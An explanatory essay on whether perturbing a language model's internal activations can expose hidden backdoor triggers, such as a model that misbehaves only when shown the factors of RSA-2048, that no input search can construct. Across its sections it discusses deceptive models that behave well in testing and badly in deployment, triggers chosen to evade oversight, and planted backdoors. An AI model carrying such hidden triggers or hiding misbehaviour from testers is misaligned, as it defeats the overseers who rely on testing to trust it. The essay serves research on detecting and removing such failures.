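# Whether activation perturbations can reach triggers that no input search can construct

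## What problem are attacks on internal states meant to solve?

In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another program) searches for inputs that make a model behave badly, and developers then train the model to behave well on those inputs. This corrects only the failures that the adversary can produce. A model could behave well on every input anyone can construct before its release and still behave badly on one that turns up later. To address such cases, AI alignment researchers have proposed letting the adversary change the numbers the model computes internally instead of its input text. Whether this works depends partly on how neural networks compute things and partly on cryptography.

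The concern is rare disasters more than ordinary mistakes. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, from high-stakes settings, where one failure can be catastrophic and worst-case performance matters. They proposed adversarial training for high-stakes settings and tried it on a system that continues stories.

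"Behaving badly" needs a definition that a developer could hope to enforce without exception. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) uses the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's notion of "acceptable" behaviour. The standard must be strict enough that developers would be satisfied with a model that always meets it and performs well on average, but loose enough that always meeting it does not make the original task much harder. Honest mistakes and doing nothing of interest are both acceptable by this standard, but deceiving the developers could well be unacceptable.

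A developer might make acceptable behaviour one of the things a model is rewarded for in training. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but points out that the resulting guarantee is weak. It covers only average behaviour on inputs like those in training, and no longer holds once the model is used on different inputs.

### A model that waits for a factorization

Christiano's example of a failure that adversarial training cannot find uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can easily multiply two primes of about 309 digits, but nobody has published a way to recover the primes from this particular product. RSA Laboratories published the number as part of a contest to encourage research on factoring, and at one time offered prizes of up to $200,000 for factoring the numbers on its list.

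Suppose a model checks whether its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048 and behaves badly only if it does. This condition is the model's trigger, and the pair of primes is a witness, meaning a string that satisfies the condition. Even an adversary who understood the model completely would be unable to write an input that makes it fail, because that would require factoring RSA-2048. Adversarial training therefore has no failing inputs to train on. But after the model is deployed, someone may factor the number and publish the result, and any web page or prompt containing the two primes will then trigger the bad behavior.

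Christiano called the example silly, and nobody expects a real model to care about this one number. The example is useful because it separates two things a tester might lack, full knowledge of the model and the ability to produce a triggering string. The adversary here lacks only the second.

Hubinger states the problem in general form. Suppose a model behaves badly on an input x exactly when a condition T(x) holds. The problem arises whenever checking T(x) is easier than generating an x that satisfies it. Hubinger's main worry is a deceptive model, one that appears aligned in training while aiming at something else in deployment. The ideal cue for such a model is one that no training process can fake. The date is a more ordinary candidate than a factorization. A tester can type any date into a prompt but cannot write next year's news, and a model that has read a lot of web text might be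 able to tell a faked date from a real one. Hubinger also allows for conditions that nobody knows to be satisfiable.

More testing of the ordinary kind does not help, and a small calculation of Hubinger's makes it clear why. Take a model that misbehaves at random, with some fixed but unknown probability on each input. Suppose that it has behaved acceptably on m test inputs, that it will meet n inputs in deployment, and that all of them come from the same distribution. Starting from a uniform prior over the unknown probability, the chance of at least one unacceptable act in deployment comes to

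n / (m + n + 1).

If a model passes a million tests and is then used a thousand times, the risk that it fails during those uses is about one in a thousand, assuming test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution. That assumption is false for a model triggered by a factorization, because the factorization never appears in test inputs but may eventually appear in deployment. So the clean tests are no evidence about how the model behaves when it receives the factorization.

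### Is RSA-2048 still out of reach?

An obvious reply is that the tester should factor the number. This suggestion is less far-fetched in 2026 than it was when Christiano wrote.

In September, smaller numbers from the same contest fell. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* describes how Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260, a number of 862 bits, in the first such record since 2020. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is the kind of chip that also trains AI models), at an estimated cost of $414,000. Then Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the two factors of a 270-digit number, which Weis had found with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Anyone can multiply those two 135-digit primes and confirm the answer in a fraction of a second. Finding them took ten days on up to 2,048 GPUs, or roughly 30 GPU-years of work, according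 to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*

A model triggered by the factors of RSA-896 would be a fair small-scale version of Christiano's example. No public source contained those factors in August, but they have been available on a web page since September.

Neither result brings RSA-2048 close. Lu and Weis both used the general number field sieve, the best publicly known method for numbers of this size, and their gains came from better engineering on better chips. For a number N the running time of the sieve grows roughly as

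exp(1.923 · (ln N)^(1/3) · (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

The formula gives a ratio of about 3.5 × 10^10 between 2,048 bits and 896 bits, the same gap that the anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists. Multiplying Weis's 30 GPU-years by that ratio gives on the order of a trillion GPU-years. This estimate is crude because the formula ignores memory and leaves out terms that matter in practice. Still, no plausible amount of engineering would close a gap that large without a better algorithm or a different kind of machine.

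A large quantum computer would be such a machine. Craig Gidney of Google estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under a week, down from an estimate of around 20 million a few years earlier, according to Jacobs' *Google research shows quantum computers could break RSA encryption sooner than expected*. A team led by the French company Alice & Bob has since put the figure at 22,593 qubits of a special design running for 3.14 days, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. No machine of either kind exists, but the estimates make it more credible that the witness will appear one day. The example depends on that and on the witness being missing now.

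In late November 2026, there were many rumours of a better factoring algorithm. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog comment that he had heard OpenAI, Anthropic or both had "Factoring in P", a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the number. He did not vouch for the rumour and later struck the comment through, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*. Some of the excitement may have come from six AI-generated papers published by Google Research. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, noted in BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) that the papers prove the running time of the existing sieve without unproven assumptions and contain no faster attack.

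The alarm had some basis, however. On December 2, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name the algorithms. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that the flaws do not affect RSA, according to 路老闆 (2026, *RSA-2048 被破解了嗎？*), but no official has confirmed this. In the newest account, published on December 6, VandeHei (2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*) writes that the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

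No one has publicly factored RSA-2048, but confidence that it will stay unfactored for decades has weakened. A lab that could factor it could put the factors in a test prompt and then use ordinary adversarial training against this particular trigger.

Mathematicians have not published a fast method for factoring, but they have not proved that one is impossible. The underlying question is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) lists it as unsolved, and it was still open in early December 2026. Its relevance to triggers is an inference from the definitions. A model that tests for its trigger during ordinary operation must do so quickly, so every trigger of this kind is quick to check. If P equalled NP and the fast method were fast in practice, an adversary who understood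 the model could construct a triggering input whenever one of reasonable length existed. Input search would then be enough, and there would be no need to attack internal states.

Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Even a proof would not show that factoring is hard, since factoring could be easy while other problems in NP are hard. It also would not show that any particular number is hard to factor, because the theory describes how difficulty grows as numbers get longer. RSA-2048 is hard in the weaker sense that nobody has published its factors and the published methods are far too slow. Christiano's argument would still work if factoring turned out to be easy, because a different puzzle can replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI report that the newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers use different mathematics, which does not share the weaknesses the two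 companies found.

### Relaxing the adversary's task

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which an adversary that cannot produce an input supplies a stand-in for it, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input. The pseudo-input might be a description, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048," which the adversary can write without factoring the number. An overseer then judges how the model would behave in the situation described, and training penalizes the model if the overseer judges that behavior unacceptable.

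The term "relaxed" comes from optimization, where one often replaces a hard search with an easier search over a larger set. Here, if every real input has a pseudo-input standing for it, and the model behaves acceptably on all pseudo-inputs, then it behaves acceptably on all real inputs, including those that nobody can write down. However, the larger set may also contain situations that could never arise, and the model has to behave well in them too.

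Christiano accordingly sets two requirements:

- It must still be easy enough for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.
- It must be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if any exists.

Letting the adversary describe triggers it can't construct is in tension with keeping the test fair to a good model. If the only permitted pseudo-inputs are real inputs, a good model has nothing extra to cope with, but the adversary must still factor RSA-2048 to produce a trigger that contains the factors. If any description is permitted, the adversary could submit "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which is one of Hubinger's examples of what the rules must exclude. No model can behave well under that description, because it already contains the bad behaviour. "An input that contains X" is acceptable, because a good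 model can still behave well when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 or any other X.

Hubinger would rather not draw this line by hand and suggests weighting pseudo-inputs by how likely they are. Treat each pseudo-input as a condition A that a real input may or may not satisfy. The probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment is then roughly the largest value, over all conditions A, of

P(A holds in deployment) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that A holds).

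Far-fetched conditions can be ignored because their first factor is tiny. For the factorization trigger, the first factor is the chance that someone's input will contain the two primes, which is small but real, and the second factor is close to one.

Estimating that second factor is the hard part of the scheme, because the overseer has no examples on which to run the model. Hubinger's answer is that the overseer can ignore any condition the model has no means of testing, since such a condition cannot change what the model does. The overseer is also a strengthened version of the model, so it should know about any condition the model knows about. That is a reasonable hope, but it depends heavily on the overseer's ability to look inside the model and understand what it finds, and Hubinger acknowledges how much the plan relies on transparency tools.

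### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A pseudo-input can be an internal state of the model instead of a description. The overseer then no longer has to guess what the model would do, because the rest of the network can run from that state and produce an output.

Today's large language models are mostly transformers, a type of neural network that processes text in a series of layers. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. Each layer reads the vectors, computes an update for every token and adds it on. Writing h(k) for the vectors after layer k, and F for the computation that the next layer performs,

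h(k+1) = h(k) + F(h(k)).

The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and another part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a given layer. They vary with the input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training.

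Two features of this design matter for triggers. First, layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, so what an early layer writes remains available to later layers unless something cancels it. Early layers could therefore do the multiplication and record whether the product is RSA-2048, and this record would be a switch that later layers could act on. Second, within a single pass, the layers after layer k depend on the text only through the activations at layer k. An adversary who could set those activations to exactly the values that the real factors would produce would therefore get the same output without needing the factors.

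The adversary starts from the activations of an ordinary input and adds a perturbation d whose length is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Latent adversarial training trains a model to behave well under such perturbations. Christiano's two requirements apply to the choice of ε, though this is again an inference. With no limit, the adversary could overwrite the internal state of a benign model and force almost any output from it, and no amount of training would make that model pass. With a very small limit, the adversary may be unable to reach the state that the factors would produce. The method needs a budget between these extremes and an adversary that can find the right perturbation without knowing the factors.

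## Why should flipping an internal switch be easier than finding the trigger?

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Adam Jermyn proposed training a model, which he called the Agent, against an adversary he called the Surgeon. Instead of writing inputs, the Surgeon edits the Agent's activations while the Agent processes an ordinary input. The Agent then continues from the edited state, and training penalizes it if it behaves badly.

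Jermyn applied this to the model that misbehaves when it sees the factors of RSA-2048. The Surgeon can make this model misbehave without having the factors. It only needs to find a switch somewhere in the middle of the network that causes bad behaviour when flipped. Jermyn compared such edits to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can put the idea of hurting people into an Agent that is reading something harmless, and the Agent has to learn not to act on it.

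A toy model with invented numbers shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the switch is a single number s, which the early layers set to 1 if the text contains the factors and to 0 otherwise. Later layers turn s into a probability of bad behaviour:

P(bad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−40 · (s − 0.5))).

The model behaves badly in about two of every billion runs on ordinary text, so testers see nothing wrong, but it behaves badly almost every time when the text contains the factors.

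An adversary who searches over text must search among on the order of 10^305 primes of the right length. The adversary can't learn from wrong guesses whether it is getting closer, because s stays at 0 whether one digit is wrong or all of them are. Editing activations is much easier. At s = 0, the logarithm of P(bad) rises with s at a slope of about 40, so a single gradient calculation shows that increasing s makes bad behaviour more likely. The same calculation covers all the other activations at that layer, so the adversary doesn't need to know beforehand which one is the switch. Once it has pushed s past 0.5, bad behaviour is more likely than good.

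The toy model makes the adversary's task easy, because its switch is a single small number that later layers respond to smoothly. How much of the advantage remains in a real network depends on how similar it is to the toy model in these respects.

### Limits on the Surgeon

Jermyn's first concern was that the Surgeon could make any model fail, however good. For example, if a language model must never write the word "kill", a Surgeon with access to the final layer can always push the activations towards the tokens that spell it. He therefore proposed keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers. The attack would then miss bad behaviour that arises entirely within those layers, but Jermyn hoped that interpretability tools could check them, as long as the number of excluded layers does not grow with the size of the model.

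He also wanted to restrict how many activations the Surgeon may change, to perhaps 10% of those in a layer, so that it cannot simply replace the Agent's whole internal state. The third limit is on size. Adding 5 to an activation is acceptable and adding a billion is not, because one extreme value can wreck the output in a way that teaches the Agent nothing. (One reader objected that a model might store its switch as a very large activation, which small edits could not imitate.)

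Jermyn expected developers to find the right limits by experiment, starting with a tightly constrained Surgeon and giving it more freedom as the Agent improved. He pointed out that an overly strong Surgeon is easy to notice, because the Agent does badly after every edit and never gets better. An overly weak Surgeon is harder to notice, because the Agent behaves well after every edit, as it also would if training had succeeded. Jermyn worried about one version of this problem, in which the Agent's computations are effectively encrypted and the Surgeon finds nothing useful to change.

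He thought the Surgeon itself should be simple, close to a fuzzer, which feeds random data to software to make it crash. It could follow the gradient of the Agent's loss, or try random edits and keep the ones that do the most damage. A large neural network might do the job better, but developers would then have to worry about whether the Surgeon was aligned.

### The training objective

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on image classifiers and on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had trained vision networks under internal perturbations, mostly to make them resist small changes to images. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers had not foreseen, including backdoors.

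They split the network into two parts. The first part, f, computes the activations at the attacked layer, and the second part, g, turns those activations into an output. For training inputs x_i with correct outputs y_i, latent adversarial training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L( g( f(x_i) + δ_i ), y_i ),

where L is the loss, a measure of how far the output is from the correct one. The inner maximization is the adversary's search. It starts from a small perturbation δ, moves it in the direction that raises the loss, shrinks it if it has become longer than ε, and repeats. The outer minimization then updates the weights of both f and g so that the model does better under the perturbation just found. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form except that δ is added to the input, giving g(f(x_i + δ_i)).

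This adversary may change every activation at the layer, without Jermyn's limit on the number of edits. Instead, Casper and colleagues clip the perturbed activations to the range between the lowest and highest values in the current batch of inputs, to keep the attack out of irrelevant regions. They take this range across all neurons together. A separate range for each neuron would prevent the adversary from flipping a switch stored in a single neuron, because that neuron would be off for every training input and its range would be a single value.

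The choice of loss also matters. Their adversary is untargeted, meaning it raises the loss in any way it can. In the toy model above, the slope of an untargeted adversary's loss at s = 0 is only about 8 × 10^-8, because the model is so likely to behave well that a small increase in s barely affects the loss. The slope is 40 if the adversary instead targets the specific bad output. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses a targeted adversary to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers.

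Casper and colleagues use activation perturbations as a stress test, not as a defense against users editing a deployed model's activations, which nobody expects. *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing* (Casper, 2024) compares the perturbations to the safety factor in construction, where engineers might design a building for five times the heaviest load it should ever carry. The comparison is helpful but incomplete. A building that holds five tons will also hold one ton, because the smaller load is part of the larger one, but a model's resistance to perturbations of length ε is evidence about a trigger only if those perturbations include the trigger's effect on the activations, or something close enough to it.

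### Internal states that no text produces

Many of the states this adversary can create do not correspond to any real input. Casper and colleagues think this is what makes the method powerful, because the adversary can cause failures that developers have no example of. Suppose a prompt in the toy model contains two wrong 309-digit numbers, and the adversary raises s from 0 to 1. The activations then contain both the wrong digits and a record that the check succeeded, a combination no text could produce. But if the later layers depend only on s, the model behaves as if the prompt had contained the correct factors.

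Casper and colleagues say such states exist because the maps from one layer to the next are typically not surjective, meaning that no input to a layer can produce certain outputs. This explanation needs correcting for transformers, because Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a layer of the standard modern design can produce any vector, given a suitable input vector.

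Modern transformers normalize the running vector h before a layer reads it, so the update F(h) that the layer adds has length at most some fixed M. Reaching a target y requires an h with h + F(h) = y, or equivalently h = y − F(h). Since y − F(h) always lies within distance M of y, the continuous map h ↦ y − F(h) sends the ball of radius M around y into itself. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, some h in that ball satisfies the equation.

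The gaps must then come from the text. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are only finitely many prompts, and their activations are isolated points in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses this to prove a theorem about activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. With probability one over the model's random initial weights, no prompt produces the steered activations. Even if someone chooses the vector to produce a match at one token, the activations differ at the next.

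In experiments on three small models, Mishra and colleagues tested an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations. It worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token every time on steered ones. They conclude that a successful attack on activations is no evidence that a text attack exists. One of their examples is a version of Llama 3 8B trained with latent adversarial training. It complied with 91% of harmful requests under steering, but with none under a simple text attack that makes the reply begin with "Here".

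The theorem is less damaging to latent adversarial training than it may sound, because it concerns exact matches. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to those of real prompts, and the adversary needs only a state that g treats the same way as the triggered one. But the theorem does rule out reading each harmful perturbation as proof of a hidden trigger, since a good model may also fail in states it will never be in.

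### What it takes to reach a trigger

Jermyn's argument combines several claims that can fail separately. Three conditions must hold for an activation attack to reach a trigger in a way that lets training remove it. Neither Jermyn nor Casper breaks the argument down this way.

- **Existence:** some perturbation within the budget makes the model behave badly.
- **Search:** the adversary's procedure finds such a perturbation in a reasonable time.
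- **Mechanism:** the perturbation causes the bad behaviour through the same internal route that the trigger would use.

Existence is the easiest condition to satisfy if the model has a switch of the kind Jermyn describes. The real factors may produce a state far from that of any training prompt, since hundreds of digits differ, but the adversary can leave the digits unchanged and perturb the activations only enough to move the switch from "off" to "on".

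A perturbation that flips the switch can exist without the adversary being able to find it. Jiang and Haghtalab make a similar point about their own theorem, which shows that an input vector exists for any output but not that anyone can compute it efficiently. Gradient methods work when a partial step towards the switch already makes bad behaviour slightly more likely. If s has no effect on later layers until it crosses a sharp threshold, the gradient at s = 0 is zero and the adversary has to guess, although the answer is still far less specific than a pair of primes.

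The mechanism condition comes from interpretability research, where people edit activations to learn how a model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an edit can produce the expected behaviour by activating a dormant pathway unrelated to how the model normally produces it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common editing methods often push activations outside their natural range. They call this harmless when the difference has no effect on later layers, and "pernicious" when it activates hidden pathways.

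The route an adversary takes to make a model misbehave can matter even if training corrects the misbehavior, as the language model Gaperon-8B illustrates. Its developers planted a harmless trigger during pretraining, a nine-token Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the trigger's signal travels through the middle layers in directions orthogonal to the one that normally represents French. Simple classifiers that read the activations there still label the text as English, and the signal turns into French only at the last layer.

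Suppose that an adversary wants this model to write French. It could push the activations along the ordinary French direction, but the push would not affect the trigger's signal, which is orthogonal to that direction. Training might then teach the model to ignore such pushes while the Latin phrase still worked. This is a prediction from the geometry, and no one has reported testing it. Training could instead disable the trigger too, if both routes pass through a later stage that training could block. That is roughly what Jermyn had in mind with intrusive thoughts, since an agent that has learned never to act on a harmful idea is safe wherever the idea came from.

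Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often optimized edits work through the wrong mechanism. They added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' behaviour was unchanged. Liu and Chen then used gradient descent to find edits that change, for example, whether a model continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". On this task, when the hidden pathways were of a kind that shows up in individual neurons, 81–100% of the successful edits got most of their effect from those pathways.

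This is bad news for interpretability but partly good news for latent adversarial training. A trigger that no tester has set off is also a pathway that stays inactive on every available prompt, and gradient search found such pathways here without being given their locations. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because Liu and Chen set their pathways to fire just beyond the highest value seen on ordinary prompts, and someone who wanted to hide a trigger would not put it there.

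In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons behaving outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of successful edits on a grammar task relied on such behaviour when Liu and Chen barred the search from the directions that carry the information. So wrong routes can exist without being planted, but they seem to be rare in most of the models tested.

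A small perturbation budget does not solve the problem either. Liu and Chen measured how far each edited state was from its nearest natural neighbours. On the pronoun task, edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than edits that worked through the normal mechanism. Penalizing unnatural activity in later layers redirected GPT-2 to its normal mechanism, cutting the share of successes that ran mainly through planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. A developer looking for triggers could not safely use this penalty, because the activity caused by a never-seen trigger would also look unnatural and the penalty would steer the adversary away from it.

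### Which layer to attack

Whether an activation attack meets Christiano's two requirements, one protecting the good model and the other helping the adversary, depends heavily on the layer.

When the perturbation is applied at the input, f does nothing. If the adversary must also supply real tokens, the attack is ordinary input search, which cannot construct the trigger, so the model with the trigger passes.

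At the output, g only converts the last vector h into a score for each token. Suppose the good token beats the bad one by a margin m = (w_good − w_bad) · h, where w_good and w_bad are the tokens' weight vectors. A perturbation of length ε can reduce this margin by up to ε · ‖w_good − w_bad‖. If m is smaller than that, the adversary wins against any model, including one with no trigger. The only defense training can provide is to increase the margins on training inputs, which gives no information about the vector f would produce on seeing the factors.

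Between these extremes, moving the attack to a later layer makes the adversary stronger, at least if we ignore the budget. Any edit at layer 10 changes the activations at layer 20 in some way, and an adversary at layer 20 could add that change directly. A later attack is also harder for a good model to withstand. Both of Christiano's requirements can hold only at a layer after the model has set the switch and before its output is determined. Because of the residual stream, the adversary does not have to attack the exact layer where the switch first appears.

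In practice, Casper and colleagues chose the layer by trial, keeping the one that gave the best mix of ordinary performance and robustness. They report that the method is sensitive to this choice, and that the size of the perturbation is hard to interpret or to set in a principled way. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they perturbed the activations just before the final averaging and classification steps. Jermyn's rule would exclude a layer this late, yet training there weakened several planted triggers. One possible reason is that the triggers were patches and objects in a picture, so training could widen the margin for the correct label until evidence from the rest of the picture outweighed them. A model built to respond to the factors of RSA-2048 would have no such competing evidence.

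In language models they attacked much earlier, at layer 3 of 24 in DeBERTa-v3-large and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7b-chat. The triggers planted in the Llama model were keywords, which a model can recognize almost immediately. Multiplying two 309-digit numbers and comparing the result with a third probably takes more than four layers, so a perturbation at layer 4 might come before the model has formed any switch to flip.

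## What if the model checks the condition only after the attacked layer?

If the attacked layer comes before the model checks the condition, the activations there may contain little more than the digits from the prompt. Whether the adversary can still succeed depends on what the later layers do with those activations. This is easiest to see in a network small enough to work through by hand.

### A network that responds to 53 and 61

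The number 3233 is the product of the primes 53 and 61. Imagine a toy network that reads two six-bit numbers and behaves badly only if they are 53 and 61, in either order. It works in three steps:

1. It stores the two numbers as twelve activations, one for each binary digit. The digits of 53 are 110101 and those of 61 are 111101.
2. It rounds each activation to 0 or 1, multiplies the two numbers and stores the product in binary.
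3. It compares the product with 3233 and stores the verdict as a single number s, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The network behaves badly if s is above 0.5.

Each step passes on only its own result. Suppose the input is 50 and 60, so the product is 3000 and s is 0. An adversary who attacks after step 3 has to change one number, raising s above 0.5. Attacking after step 2 is nearly as easy, because the adversary can overwrite the product with 3233, which is publicly known. After step 1, however, the network holds only the two candidate factors, and the adversary has to replace them with the correct ones. Turning 50 and 60 into 53 and 61 means changing four particular activations out of twelve.

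The hard part is finding a pattern that works, since even a small perturbation can produce one. Each of the four activations has to move just past 0.5, so the perturbation has a length of about √(4 × 0.5²) = 1, compared with 0.5 for flipping s. With a budget of 1.74, the adversary could write any of the 4,096 possible patterns. But only two of them work, and, as in a search over text, a wrong guess gives no hint of which ones. The rounding also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. A computer can try all 4,096 patterns in an instant, but the factors of RSA-2048 have about 1,024 bits each, which makes 2^2048 patterns, far too many to try.

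### Why a successful perturbation reveals the factors

The adversary might find a search that does better than blind guessing, but any search that succeeds also factors the number. A reader of Jermyn's proposal informally suggested that the edits needed upstream of a switch might be as hard to find as the factors themselves. The proof below is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

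Let N be the number, f the layers up to the attacked one, and g the layers after it. Suppose that g begins with a step R, which rounds certain activations to bits and reads off two whole numbers p and q. Suppose also that g behaves badly only if p and q are both greater than 1 and multiply to N. Then for every input x and every perturbation d,

if g( f(x) + d ) is bad, then R( f(x) + d ) = (p, q) with p · q = N.

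Someone who wants to factor N can run the first layers on any input x, use the inner search to find a d that causes bad behavior, add d to the activations and apply R. This gives the two factors, which they can check with one multiplication. The procedure takes as long as the inner search plus part of one forward pass, so a fast inner search would give a fast factoring method. If the search works only one time in a hundred, so does the factoring method, but they can run it again.

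The result holds for any search method, including gradient descent, random edits and edits by a person who understands every weight in the network. It also holds for perturbations of any length. The weights do not reveal the factors of N, because the network's comparison uses only N.

No theorem can rule out a fast attack on the RSA-2048 model, because a short program that prints the factors exists, even though nobody has published it. The proof shows only that a successful search yields the factors. The usual kind of cryptographic theorem would require a model for each N, with N drawn at random from ever longer numbers. A search that quickly defeated those models would be a fast general factoring algorithm, which cryptographers assume does not exist.

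### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs four assumptions:

- Factoring N is infeasible.
- The later layers really do round, so that a near miss counts as a miss.
- Nothing else in the attacked activations can make the later layers behave badly.
- The adversary attacks only one layer, and the check has not yet begun there.

If factoring turned out to be easy, another puzzle could take its place in the proof.

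The toy network has to round its activations before multiplying, because otherwise the puzzle is easy. Without rounding, the adversary could write 60 in binary into the first six activations and 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.4417, 1 into the other six. Read as binary digits, the second six come to about 53.883, and 60 × 53.883 is 3233 to within rounding error. Clipping would not prevent this, because every activation is already between 0 and 1. The same method works for RSA-2048, since the adversary can choose one factor and divide the modulus by it to get the other.

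Neural networks compute continuous functions, so they can only approximate rounding to 0 or 1 with a steep ramp around 0.5, and an activation that lands on the ramp comes out as a fraction. A network could also test whether any activation is on the ramp and, if so, treat the check as failed. In theory, then, a continuous network can satisfy the assumption exactly. But a network trained only on clean digits would have no obvious reason to learn such a test.

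The requirement that nothing else can cause bad behavior is much harder to meet. A model that can behave badly contains a mechanism for doing so. The proof requires that no perturbation at the attacked layer can start that mechanism without the factors, but in a transformer there is a simple way to try.

### Writing the switch before the model computes it

Suppose that a transformer does its check in layers 11 to 20 and writes the verdict along a direction u in the residual stream, where u is a vector of length 1. Layer 21 reads the verdict and acts on it. The adversary attacks at layer 10, before the check has begun, and adds c · u to the activations. Since each layer only adds to the stream, layer 21 finds

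u · h(20) = u · h(10) + c + Σ u · F(h(k)), summed over k = 10 to 19,

where h(10) stands for the activations before the attack. If the candidate factors are wrong and the layers in between write nothing else along u, the sum is zero. Layer 21 then finds c, and the adversary can set c to whatever value means "match".

The same is true of the toy network if it keeps its earlier results, as a transformer would. It then needs 25 activations: twelve for the candidates, twelve for the product and one for the verdict. The verdict activation is still empty after step 1, so the adversary can write a 1 there without changing the candidates. If step 3 adds its verdict of 0 to that 1, the sum is still 1, and the network behaves badly even though nobody has factored 3233.

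This is the main weakness of the argument from late checking. It also restores the gradient, because a small push along u at layer 10 reaches layer 21 without passing through the rounding. A model can avoid the problem by using the verdict inside the layer that computes it, or by erasing whatever is already stored along u.

The first is possible because each layer has internal neurons whose values never enter the residual stream. These neurons could complete the comparison and respond to it immediately, but their response must still enter the stream. If they write something like a plan to produce harmful text, which later layers carry out, the adversary can write that plan at layer 10 instead. If they write the bad token directly in the last layer, they are in the region that Jermyn put off limits to the adversary.

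### Do later layers erase what an adversary writes?

The attack at layer 10 relies on the standard picture of the residual stream, in which what a layer writes stays until a later layer overwrites it. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) starts from the same picture. How often later layers overwrite earlier ones has to be measured.

Later layers can erase what an earlier layer wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) followed the output of one attention head in a four-layer transformer. The output stayed almost intact through the second layer, but six of the eight heads in the third layer removed about 91% of it. When the researchers prevented those heads from reading the output, most of the erasure stopped. The heads were therefore responding to what was in the stream, and they would probably remove an adversary's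 copy of the same vector too. This evidence comes from only one head in a very small model.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found something similar on a larger scale. In five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it wrote, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. To see which parts, they approximated a layer's response to small changes by a linear map and split its input into directions. A perturbation Δ along a direction with eigenvalue λ leaves roughly

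(1 + λ) · Δ

in the stream. For the directions in which the previous layer had written most strongly, λ clustered around −1, where the layer cancels the perturbation completely, and around 0.5, where it makes the perturbation half as large again.

An adversary's switch might fall into either group or neither. About three-quarters of the eigenvalues in Llama 3.1 8B were negative, so some damping is likely. If each of ten layers removed 10% of the perturbation, 35% would remain, and the adversary would have to start with a perturbation about three times as large. That matters if the budget is tight, but it does not make the search hard, because a gradient computed through all the layers already includes the damping and favors directions that survive it.

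A perturbation can also have lasting effects after its original direction has faded. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B while it read one of several sentences. The component along the added vector decayed exponentially over later layers. Yet the model could often identify which of ten sentences they had altered, with up to 88% accuracy when they intervened in the first few layers. In a version with five sentences, a simple readout of the stream gave the right answer 28% of the time at layer 4 and 72% at layer 20. Attention had moved the information elsewhere before the original vector faded. This would not help an attack on a switch that later layers read only along u, but the experiment shows that a decaying vector is weak evidence that an attack has failed.

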